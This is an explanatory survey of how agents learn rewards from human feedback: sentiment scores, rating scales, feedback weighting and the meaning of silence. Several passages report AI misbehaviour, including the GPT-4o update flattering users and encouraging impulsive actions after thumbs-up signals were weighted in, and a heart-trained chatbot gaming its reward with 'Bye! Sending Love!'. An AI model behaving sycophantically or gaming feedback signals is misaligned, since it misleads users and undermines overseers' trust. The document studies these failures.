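The program then looks for values of the features (colours and shapes) that would explain the scores. If ζ is the sentiment score, f lists how often each feature occurs in the target and w lists the unknown values, the model is

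ζ = f · w + noise

Suppose the learner collects two pink objects and one yellow one, and the teacher writes "Good job", which scores 15. The program starts with an estimate of 0 for each colour's value, and a variance of 25 for each value and for the noise. After the praise, it estimates pink at 5 and yellow at 2.5, since the praise could be for either colour. Then the teacher writes "yellow is bad", which scores −15. The estimate for yellow drops to −5.5. The estimate for pink rises to 8.2, even though the second message didn't mention pink, because if yellow is bad, pink must account for the earlier praise.

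Here the score is evidence about the task's rewards, so repeating "Good job" for the same objects confirms an estimate instead of adding more reward. Doubling all the sentiment scores would double the estimated values but wouldn't change which objects the learner prefers.

Sumers and colleagues built three artificial learners, two based on sentiment and one a neural network. All three learned when paired with new human teachers. The best one, a sentiment-based learner that made extra assumptions about what teachers leave unsaid, came close to the human learners, even though the humans could see their scores. Both sentiment-based learners need a programmer to link words to features of the task. The neural network learned these links from the human games and did about as well as the simpler sentiment-based learner.

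### Signals with no known meaning

A teacher might also use words or sounds that no one has labelled. In the corridor, suppose the goal is either cell 4 or cell 2, and the teacher responds with two unknown words, "blick" and "dax". Moving right from cell 1 is correct for both goals. The agent hears "blick" after moving right from cell 1 and "dax" after moving left, so "blick" is probably praise. It then moves right from cell 3 and hears "blick" again. Cell 4 is the better guess, because if the goal were cell 2, the teacher would have used the same word for a correct move and an incorrect one.

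This can fail if the possible tasks are mirror images. If the goal could be at either end of the corridor and the trainer says "blick" after every move right, "blick" could mean "good" because the goal is on the right, or "wrong" because it is on the left. Both explanations fit perfectly, no matter how long the training lasts.

Real signals vary each time, so the program has to learn what praise and blame typically sound like while it works out the task. Najar and Chetouani describe systems by Grizou and colleagues that do this with expectation maximisation, which alternates between two estimates. The program uses its current estimate of the task to infer which signals were praise. It then updates its model of the signals and uses that model to revise its estimate of the task. The robot needs a list of possible tasks and a way to plan for each one. The first version interpreted speech. *Interactive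 Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) tested learning tasks and meanings together on simulated and real recordings of brain activity, where a person can't simply tell the programmer which signal means "wrong".

### Should "great" count for more than "good"?

Once the sign of the reward is known, "great" could get a larger number than "good". This assumes that stronger praise means a better action, which Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) question in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. A strong remark might instead mean that the trainer is sure the action was right, or it might express frustration or a judgement of how training is going overall.

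On the certainty interpretation, a stronger remark should have a larger effect on the probability that the action was right. Suppose a trainer's "great" is correct 90% of the time and "good" 70% of the time. In Advise, a "great" would multiply the odds that the action is right by 9 and a "good" by 2.3, so one "great" would count for as much as about 2.6 "good"s. A researcher could check these reliabilities by testing the trainer on actions already known to be right or wrong, but couldn't check an arbitrary table of rewards this way.

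How certain a person is that one action is better can easily be out of proportion to how much better it is. In cell 1, the normal step right is worth 6.2 and the slow step 5.2, so a person may be completely sure that the normal step is better, and say so emphatically, although it is worth only one point more. Frustration is even more misleading. A trainer may say "no" to the first step into the wall and shout it at the fifth, although the fifth step was no worse than the first.

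Loftin and colleagues used one level of praise and one of blame, and counted only the last remark about each action. Someone who presses the wrong button can correct it immediately, and a burst of excited presses does not leave a large total that later remarks have to outweigh. But using a single level of praise discards any extra information in "great".

### Thumbs up against a score out of ten

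Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested how much of that information is worth keeping. They showed 90 online workers 200 short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10. The second 100 clips were copies of the first 100, which the workers weren't told, so the researchers could see how often people agreed with themselves. The last column gives the agreement expected from someone who picked every available answer equally often at random:

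| Feedback | What counts as agreement | Average agreement | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

The exact score is therefore unreliable, but the rough level is about as repeatable as a thumbs up. Scoring took hardly any extra time. Whole sessions averaged just under 30 minutes with scores and a little over 29 with the two buttons.

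Feedback varied more between people than within one person's feedback. On average, a worker's scores had a significantly different distribution from those of 84% of the other workers, compared with 58% for the "good" and "bad" buttons. Yu and colleagues also compared the feedback with three targets, each of which they associate with a learning method: Q-values (TAMER), the ranking of the actions (policy shaping) and advantages (COACH). They found no significant difference between buttons and scores on any of the three. This gives no reason to dismiss scores as noise, though it doesn't prove that scores and buttons are equally informative.

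The main difficulty is choosing which rating counts as zero. Suppose a generous person gives good moves a 9 and bad moves a 6. Subtracting the midpoint of 5 turns these into +4 and +1. TAMER, which makes no random moves, could then get stuck on a bad move, because +1 is higher than the 0 for a move it hasn't tried.

Yu and colleagues' solution, STEADY, finds a separate zero point for each person. It splits the person's first 20 scores at their average into a high group and a low group, then adds each later score to whichever group makes the two more distinct. The group determines the reward's sign, so the generous person's 6 becomes negative. The farther a score lies from the other group, the larger the reward or penalty.

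The researchers trained 45 TAMER agents for each type of feedback, one per worker, and ran every agent ten times on the real robot. Total reward could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on STEADY's numbers scored 4.22 points higher on average than agents trained on "good" and "bad", and 5.12 higher than agents trained on raw scores minus 5. Raw scores therefore did slightly worse than "good" and "bad", and helped only after STEADY corrected them. No agents were trained on STEADY's signs alone, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the strength of the feedback and how much from a better zero point.

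### What people give points for

Even a consistent scorer can be hard to learn from. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The robot had to find the one valid group of three among 12 cards. Nearly everyone gave a correct answer a 10, but they disagreed about partial credit. Nine people based it only on how many of the chosen cards belonged to the solution, seven only on how many rules the three cards satisfied, and the other 20 on both.

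Georgiou and colleagues fitted a simple scoring rule to each person's feedback, then used it to train a neural network on 10 million simulated boards of eight cards each. The robot itself didn't learn during the sessions. After training, accuracy ranged from 3.2% to 100% and averaged 62.9%. The teacher's knowledge of machine learning or of the game made no significant difference. The rules applied each person's standard consistently, so inconsistency can't explain the failures. The partial credit itself must have made the task easier or harder to learn, and a bigger number can help only if it measures something the learner can use.

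Scores may also leave out what the programmer wants to know. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), people watched robot demonstrations and gave either an ordinary score or an estimate of progress towards finishing the task. The scores reflected how clean the demonstration was, but only the progress estimates indicated whether the robot had finished. Progress estimates also varied less between people, especially for failed demonstrations, where the standard deviation was 15.6 for progress and 28.3 for scores. Because progress describes a state, it could serve as a potential.

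Two other experiments support a moderate amount of detail. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that both too few and too many rating levels can hurt learning. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) asked people to compare two pieces of behaviour with a slider instead of picking the better one. The slider significantly improved learning, although people found a plain choice slightly easier. Since the slider recorded comparisons, the result doesn't show that a lone score would work as well.

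### A signal that never stops

In *GUIDE: Real-Time Human-Shaped Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) take the opposite approach to Loftin and colleagues and collect feedback in as much detail as possible. A person moves a mouse pointer over a window to show how well the agent is doing, and the pointer's position gives a number at every step, without any button presses.

The designers assume that people react with a constant delay. They shift the signal back by 2 seconds in a bowling game and by 1 second in two maze games, then add it to the task reward, as in ordinary reward shaping.

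While the person gives feedback, a neural network learns to predict it. After 10 minutes the person stops, and the network supplies the feedback for another 10 minutes.

Fifty people with no training in the method took part. The agent had to find a treasure in one maze and catch an opponent in the other. It could see only part of each maze and received a reward of 10 for success and −1 for each step. When the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests gave the feedback, success rates were up to 30% higher than those of the same learning algorithm without human feedback. GUIDE also matched that algorithm's performance in half the training time. In bowling, it had only a slight advantage.

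This is good evidence that ordinary people's feedback can work as reward, even with a discount factor of 0.99. It is consistent with the loops in the earlier experiments, because GUIDE's agent also received a task reward with a penalty for every step, and each maze run lasted at most 15 seconds.

The evidence that a continuous signal beats discrete remarks is much weaker. Across all 50 people, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 points higher than a version of Deep TAMER with discrete feedback. But Deep TAMER received no task reward, so the two systems differed in more than the type of feedback. A fair test would combine each type of feedback with the same task reward and use the same learning algorithm. The continuous signal may also be imprecise, since Ji and Chen found that people's scores were inconsistent.

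### How much should a remark count?

When the learner also has a task reward, the programmer has to balance it against the reward from remarks. Jeon and colleagues' robot received 0.5 for levelling the table and −0.3 for an action that left it tilted. If the sentiment program mistakes criticism of the tilting action for "Well done" and scores it 0.8, the total is −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5, the same as the correct action earns without a remark. Multiplying the reward for every remark by 0.25 would reduce that total to −0.1, so the tilting action would earn less than the correct one. It would also reduce the reward for genuine praise to a quarter of its value.

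No single weight is right for the whole of training, because the learner's own estimates improve and the person's may not. Suppose a person's rating of an action has a typical error of 2 points, and the return from a single run has a typical error of 10. Both are correct on average, and their errors are independent. The most accurate combination weights each source by 1 divided by the square of its error. After n runs, the person's share should be

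(1/4) / (1/4 + n/100)

This share is 96% after one run, 50% after 25 runs and 6% after 400. A fixed share of 50% is too small at first and too large later. Its typical error is 5.1 points after one run and 1.0 after 400, compared with 2.0 and 0.5 for the best combination.

The weight β that Knox and Stone used shrinks in roughly this pattern, but on a schedule. The calculation suggests that the weight should instead depend on how often the agent has tried an action in a particular state. When a well-trained agent reaches a room for the first time, its experience there is as unreliable as it was on the first day, so a weight that has shrunk everywhere would discard good advice.

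Jeon and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about early and late feedback. They gave their robot 100 remarks over 20,000 simulated episodes, either all at the start or in groups of 10 every 2,000 episodes. The table shows how many of 30 training runs ended with the best policy, for two common methods of adjusting a neural network:

| Adjustment method | No remarks | All at the start | Spread out |
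|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| Adam | 73% | 96% | 60% |

Early remarks helped, and spread-out ones either made no difference or did harm. Jeon and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the network's error when remarks resumed. A fixed weight could explain these jumps, because an action that had reliably earned 0.5 would earn 1.3 when someone said "Well done". With only 30 runs per setting, the fall from 73% to 60% amounts to four runs and could be chance. The experiment also varied the timing of the remarks, not their weight, so it doesn't directly test a shrinking weight.

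### Thumbs up for ChatGPT

The same balancing problem arises with language models. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that the signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update it discusses added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user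 feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

A small change in a signal's weight can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the second signal has weight w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.4w and 0.6 + 0.9w. The honest answer scores higher when w is below 0.4. Just above 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, and training makes it steadily more likely, even if neither the signals nor users' preference for flattery has changed.

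OpenAI hasn't said what weights it used or how the model would have behaved without the thumbs signal. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the buttons. But the episode does show why user approval is a poor test of a model that was rewarded for user approval. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down, their choices between answers and how they used the product. The results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

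Fading out the thumbs signal, as Knox and Stone did with their trainers' remarks, would not necessarily solve this problem, because a widespread liking for agreement is a consistent bias, not a random error. A lower weight might keep the honest answer's reward higher, but determining how low to set it would require an independent test of honesty. OpenAI has said it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

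Another response is to change what the number measures. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up comes moments after the answer, when a user may be delighted with bad advice. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down may also deserve different weights. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up can mean that the answer was right or merely pleasant to read.

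## What does silence mean?

Any algorithm that learns from remarks must also handle the steps that get none, and there are usually many. The Mario volunteers stayed silent on 98.5% of decisions. The algorithm can record a reward of 0 for such a step, skip it, or treat the silence as evidence about whether the action was right.

### Zero is also a score

Recording 0 for silence is neutral only if the average step has a reward of 0. Suppose the corridor has no prize at the goal and every step gives a reward of −1. The walk to the goal then has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The agent learns these rewards only from a person who calls them out, and who can't see the wall next to cell 1. When the agent pushes against that wall, the person says nothing and the agent records 0, which is better than the −1 for any other step. Its best policy is then to push against the wall forever, for a return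 of 0.

When a teacher mostly praises, counting silence as 0 can make a learner undervalue correct moves. If a correct move earns +1 once and is then followed by silence nine times, a learner that averages its scores values the move at 0.1. The effect depends on the algorithm, though. In COACH, a 0 leaves the policy unchanged.

Work on "monitored" decision problems avoids the issue by separating the reward from what the agent observes of it. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the environment produces a reward at every step, but when the agent can't observe it, the agent receives a special symbol instead of a number. If a human supervisor leaves the room, the agent stops seeing rewards, but the task stays the same. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) contrasts this with sparse rewards, where the agent observes an actual reward of 0 on most steps. In one of its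 examples, the agent can accept a penalty to switch monitoring on. The best policy is to walk to the rewarding cell with monitoring off, since the agent gets the reward whether or not it sees it.

TAMER and Advise skip steps that the person doesn't comment on, which avoids giving those steps a false reward of zero. But this discards information if the person is more likely to stay silent after some kinds of action than after others.

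### A model of when people stay silent

Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and withhold them otherwise. A dog that gets no treat can infer that it did something wrong. If the trainer only scolds, silence would mean that the dog behaved correctly. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues built this inference into an algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014).

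SABL assumes that the trainer has one right action in mind for each situation and responds in two stages. The trainer first judges whether the agent's action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. Then the trainer decides whether to say anything. After an action that seems right, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it. After one that seems wrong, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise criticises it. The two μ values describe the trainer's strategy.

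There are two ways for silence to follow a right action: the trainer judged it correctly and kept quiet, or misjudged it and kept quiet. The same is true of a wrong action, which gives

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε) μ⁺ + ε μ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = ε μ⁺ + (1 − ε) μ⁻

Suppose the agent has four actions to choose from, each with a probability of 0.25 of being the right one. Let ε be 0.1, and let the trainer be reward-focused, with μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. Silence then has a probability of 0.18 after a right action and 0.82 after a wrong one. If the agent tries an action and hears nothing, Bayes' rule gives

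0.25 × 0.18 / (0.25 × 0.18 + 0.75 × 0.82) = 0.07

The other three actions rise to 0.31 each, so the agent will try one of them next. If the trainer is punishment-focused instead, with the two μ values exchanged, the same silence raises the action's probability to 0.60. The table shows the probability that the action is right after a single response:

| Trainer | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | After "good" | After silence | After "wrong" |
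|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The trainer's strategy doesn't change what a spoken remark means. SABL interprets "good" and "wrong" the same way as the single-action version of Advise, with C = 1 − ε. If the trainer is balanced (μ⁺ = μ⁻), SABL also ignores silence, as Advise does, so the agent is right to skip steps that get no comment.

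Trying to get the same effect by giving silence a better number, such as +0.5 with a punishment-focused trainer, can backfire, as Loftin and colleagues explain. If an action receives one "good", worth +1, and then silence, its average reward falls to 0.75 and keeps falling with each further silence, so the agent may eventually switch to another action. Under SABL, with the values in the table, the first silence after the "good" raises the probability that the action is right from 0.75 to 0.93.

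### Working out the trainer's strategy

SABL must be given μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance, and wrong values can severely harm learning. If they are set for a punishment-focused trainer but the trainer is reward-focused, the agent treats the silence after each mistake as approval.

A second algorithm, inferring-SABL (I-SABL), estimates the trainer's strategy during training. Explicit remarks soon make the right action clear in some situations. The agent can then look at how the trainer responded to right and wrong actions in those situations and use the pattern to interpret silence elsewhere.

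One version of I-SABL is limited to the three strategies in the table, with ε lowered to 0.05. Suppose all three are equally likely at first, and the trainer says nothing after an action already known to be wrong. A reward-focused trainer would stay silent 86% of the time, a punishment-focused one 14% and a balanced one 10%. The probability that the trainer is reward-focused therefore rises from 33% to 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.14 + 0.10) = 78%. A second silence after a wrong action raises it to 96%.

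The general version allows any values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ from 0 to 1. It uses expectation maximisation to estimate the strategy and the right actions in turn. For each situation, it picks the action with the highest value of

w (n⁺ − n⁻) + w₀ n⁰

where n⁺, n⁻ and n⁰ count the times the action met with praise, blame and silence. The weight w is always positive when trainers are right more often than not. The weight w₀ is negative if the history points to a reward-focused trainer, positive if it points to a punishment-focused one, and near 0 for a balanced one. If the agent were certain of the reward-focused strategy in the table, each silence would count as about 0.7 of a "wrong".

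### Did reading silence help?

Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms online with volunteers, who taught a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so the dog could not exploit a loop.

The first study compared SABL with two learners that averaged numerical scores of +1 and −1. One ignored silence, like TAMER, and the other scored it as 0. The dog learned the right response to all 12 points in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with the learner that ignored silence and 19% with the one that scored it as 0.

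We can learn little about silence from this, however, because SABL was set up for a balanced trainer and therefore ignored silence too. Its advantage must have come from how it handled explicit remarks. It treated them as evidence and counted only the last remark about each action, while the other two learners added up all the remarks.

The second study compared SABL, still ignoring silence, with I-SABL. Of the 43 people who took part, 26 finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two were about equally fast at getting half or three quarters of the responses right, and I-SABL did better only after that. This fits the explanation, since I-SABL needs some explicit remarks before it can infer what silence means.

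The participants in the second study came from dog-training forums, where trainers commonly reward good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour. Loftin and colleagues suggest that this is why SABL did so much worse than in the first study. These volunteers were close to ideal for I-SABL, and the study didn't include the numerical learners.

Simulated trainers show how the result depends on strategy. On a grid of 15 × 15 cells, the learner had to work out which of 192 tasks the trainer had in mind. The table gives the average number of steps it took:

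| Trainer | I-SABL | SABL, ignoring silence | SABL, told the true strategy | SABL, told the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 47 | – |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | 51 | Usually failed |

Inferring the trainer's strategy took almost no extra steps when the trainer was balanced and saved more than half of the steps when the trainer wasn't. A punishment-focused trainer made only 15 remarks on average before I-SABL identified the task, compared with 54 for a reward-focused one. As the learner improves, the punishment-focused trainer has less to criticise, and the learner treats the growing silence as confirmation. These trainers followed the model exactly, though, so the figures are a best case.

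### Which strategies people use

Loftin and colleagues counted a session as balanced if the person commented on more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones. They also ran the dog task on Mechanical Turk, where some workers trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead:

| Strategy | Volunteers | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
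| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Recruitment probably explains much of the difference. Both volunteer studies sought out dog trainers, and in the first, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a bonus if the learner reached 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason to comment on everything. The learner's appearance had no significant effect on strategy. When the dog cried out after each punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% without the cry, but this difference wasn't significant either.

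Silence was often informative among volunteers, and when it was, it nearly always meant "wrong". Paid workers were silent much less often.

Some people also changed strategy partway through. In the first volunteer study, about 7% of sessions went from reward-focused to balanced. One participant rewarded every correct response at first, then only a random subset once the dog had improved, so silence meant "wrong" early on but carried little information later. I-SABL assumes a fixed strategy, so it would be slow to detect such a change.

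### Silence in Pac-Man

In their Pac-Man study, Cederborg and colleagues told teachers what their silence would mean. The 26 teachers watched recorded games and pressed "c" for a correct action or "b" for a bad one. On average, they were silent 30% of the time.

The teachers first judged two videos without instructions about silence. Half were then told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that silence would mean it could have done better. All of them judged the same two videos again, flipped left to right so that they looked new. Because all the teachers judged the same moves, any difference in the learner's results had to come from their feedback.

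A Q-learner then played 1,000 games with the help of each set of judgements, using Advise. The table gives its average score on the two boards:

| Teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

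When people were told that silence meant "good", they lost most or all of their lead over the simulated teacher, which recognised only one way of winning. The learner seems not to have interpreted silence in this comparison. If so, the drop is easy to explain, because these teachers were allowed to stay silent about reasonable moves and the learner missed the praise their silence implied.

Cederborg and colleagues then had the learner count each silence as a "good" or as a "bad". Counting it as "good" improved the scores on both boards. Even when the teachers had been told that silence meant "bad", counting it as "good" worked better than counting it as "bad".

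Cederborg and colleagues suggest that treating silence as approval may have worked because so many of the recorded moves were good, even if people don't naturally mean silence as approval. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, and their moves were much better than random ones. In a separate test, labelling every move in the videos "good" worked significantly better than labelling every move "bad". If 80% of the recorded moves were good and silence carried no information, labelling the silent moves "good" would still be correct 80% of the time.

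In SABL, this depends on the starting probability that an action is correct. The four-action example began at 0.25 because the agent knew nothing. A competent player's move starts much higher, and even silence from a somewhat reward-focused teacher might not lower it below one half. A default reading of silence that works for a skilled agent could therefore fail for a beginner.

### Silence about middling actions

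He, Chen and An (2020) note in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* that silence may also mean the person is confused, or considers the action "not bad" but short of "good". They object to I-SABL's assumption that only the best action deserves praise. In their model, praise becomes less likely and blame more likely as an action gets further from the one the person prefers.

They tested this with 40 students who taught a system how bright they wanted a lamp in three situations, such as reading. There were ten brightness levels, and neighbouring ones were hard to tell apart. The new method needed 6.0 steps per situation, I-SABL needed 8.2, and a standard learner that scored silence as 0 needed 14.7. Students who set the level directly took 7.9 steps.

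The result supports graded praise more than any interpretation of silence. The standard learner was designed to keep exploring, which would slow it down here anyway. The students' silence was also deliberate, because they had to press a button marked "No Feedback".

The formula doesn't fully capture "not bad" either. The probability of silence is one minus the probabilities of praise and criticism. In this model it moves steadily from its value for the best action to its value for the worst, so it can't peak in between, as it would for someone who praises good actions, criticises bad ones and says nothing about the rest.

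### When almost every answer meets silence

Silence is the normal response to a chatbot. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of a chat tool for software developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. People sometimes react in words instead, but *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages. This is partly because satisfied users often just end the conversation.

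At such low rates, a single silence is almost no evidence of whether an answer was good or bad. Suppose 0.2% of good answers and 0.02% of bad ones get a heart. A heart then multiplies the odds that an answer was good by 10, while the lack of one divides them by about 1.002.

Meta treated silence as 0 when it trained a reward model on users' reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. They labelled those messages 1 and all others 0, then trained the model to predict the label from the conversation.

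This is sound for predicting hearts, because a message without a heart really did get none. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But using the prediction as a measure of quality causes problems. Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, so the model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Users also often used hearts to close a conversation warmly, and a chatbot trained too hard on the signal learned to write "Bye! Sending Love!"

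Han and colleagues limited the damage by combining the signal with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The chatbot got 9.7% more hearts from real users when hearts had a weight of 0.1, and 28% more when they had a weight of 0.3. Its helpfulness and safety scores fell at both weights, and helpfulness fell further at the higher one.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar problems with models that predict a thumbs-up. Users tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and press it when they got a concrete answer. A model trained on this pattern scored long answers above useful questions. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied by activity, such as romantic role-play or making images, so the model could predict reactions well from the activity alone. The developers did not train directly on these predictions and used them only as one of several scores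 for ranking candidate answers.

### Estimating quality from a few thumbs

The people who do react aren't a random sample. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are good. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones react, the company sees 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. It would conclude that 29% of the answers are good, when 80% are.

Some of this bias comes from differences between topics. If people rate coding answers ten times as often as recipes, the average rating mostly reflects coding. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) sort conversations into topics automatically, estimate the quality of answers in each topic from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and weight the topics by their share of all conversations.

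Weighting by topic doesn't help if unhappy users react more often within every topic, and the counts don't show whether they do. In the example, users would also give 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down if only 400 of the answers were good and 2% of satisfied users and 3.3% of dissatisfied users reacted. Both explanations fit the counts perfectly, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

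Morandi and Viswanathan confirmed this on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's ratings as the truth and simulating users who reacted selectively. The plain average of the thumbs was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Versions of their method without outside knowledge of reaction rates were off by 22 to 33 points, while those given rough prior estimates of the rates were off by 4 to 13 points.

They write that an operator can get the necessary figures from the feedback channel, by measuring how often thumbs-up arrive and by how much thumbs-down outnumber them. That seems too optimistic, since each figure is the same under both explanations above. The operator needs to know how likely a satisfied user is to react compared with a dissatisfied one, and finding that out would take something like a survey of users who stayed silent.

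### Reward models that allow for silence

Estimating average quality is only useful for monitoring. To train a chatbot, a company needs a judgement of each answer. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to get one from actions users take for their own purposes, such as copying or sharing an answer.

These data contain no definite negative examples. A user who copies an answer presumably liked it, but one who doesn't may have read it, found it useful and moved on. The chance of a reaction also varies with the kind of answer. People often copy a good answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. Not copying is therefore stronger evidence against a factual answer than against a casual reply.

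The method, ImplicitRM, treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

copied = liked × active

Here "liked" is 1 if the user was satisfied, and "active" is 1 if the user would copy a satisfying answer on that occasion. These two values sort answers into four groups, and the user copies only those that are both liked and active.

For each answer, one small neural network estimates p, the probability that the user liked it, and another estimates t, the probability that the user was active. If the answer wasn't copied, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

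p (1 − t) / (1 − p t)

Suppose p is 0.7. For a factual answer with t = 0.9, the formula gives 0.07 / 0.37 = 0.19, so the missing copy is strong evidence of dissatisfaction. For casual conversation with t = 0.05, it gives 0.69, so the missing copy is very weak evidence. This is SABL's reasoning for a trainer who never criticises or errs, and whose μ⁺ depends on the topic.

The program repeatedly uses the current networks to calculate these probabilities, then trains both networks on them. The uncopied factual answer counts as 19% of a positive example and 81% of a negative one. A copied answer always counts as a full positive example.

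Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets of rated answers. They hid the ratings, simulated which answers would get a reaction, and checked how well each reward model recovered the hidden ratings. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the model explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
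| Best rival method on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| ImplicitRM, no liked answers among the silent ones | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| ImplicitRM, activity network switched off | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

Counting silence as negative did poorly on the first two datasets, though some rival methods did as badly or worse. The best rivals, which allow for people liking an answer without saying so, did almost as well as ImplicitRM. ImplicitRM also produced a safer chatbot. When Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train a model with 7 billion parameters, it scored 0.93 for safety on a set of harmful requests with ImplicitRM, and 0.84 when silence was counted as negative.

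The simulation was easier than real use because reactions were more common. Even at the lowest rate tested, 10% of the good answers drew a reaction, far above the rates for hearts and thumbs. The chance of a reaction also depended on whether the answer was good, not on its topic, so the simulation didn't reproduce the difference between factual questions and casual chat that motivates the method.

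Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct, but the data determine only the product of p and t, a deeper problem that also affects averages of thumbs. If users copy 8% of a certain kind of answer, they might like 80% of those answers and be active 10% of the time, or like 10% and be active 80% of the time. The formulas treat p and t symmetrically, so the copy data alone can't establish which network has learned to recognise good answers.

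Ignoring silence avoids these assumptions. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, does this with small language models that shop online for a simulated user and train every night on the day's successes. A separate model classifies the user's reaction as a yes, a no or unclear. Silence and a vague "hmm" both count as unclear, and the learner learns nothing from either.

Polite words were a bigger danger than silence. When users said thanks after a failed attempt, an early version of the reader mistook it for approval, and three of the five learners that relied on this version collapsed after their first night of training. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict at all. With that version, four of five learners stayed close for two weeks to one that was given the true outcomes. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 the learners were doing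 no better than a model that judged its own work.

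## When comments are rare, late or stop

Even a learner that interprets silence correctly has less to learn from when people say little. The Mario volunteers commented on 1.5% of decisions. At that rate, an agent has to make the same move in the same state about 46 times to have an even chance of hearing at least one remark about it. Remarks may also be late or wrong, and the person may leave before the agent has learned the task. These problems often occur together, but they do different damage and have different remedies.

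### A simulated observer who is slow and then leaves

Arakawa and colleagues designed DQN-TAMER to cope with all of them. It trains two separate neural networks. Q learns from the task reward by deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a network, and H learns to predict remarks. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

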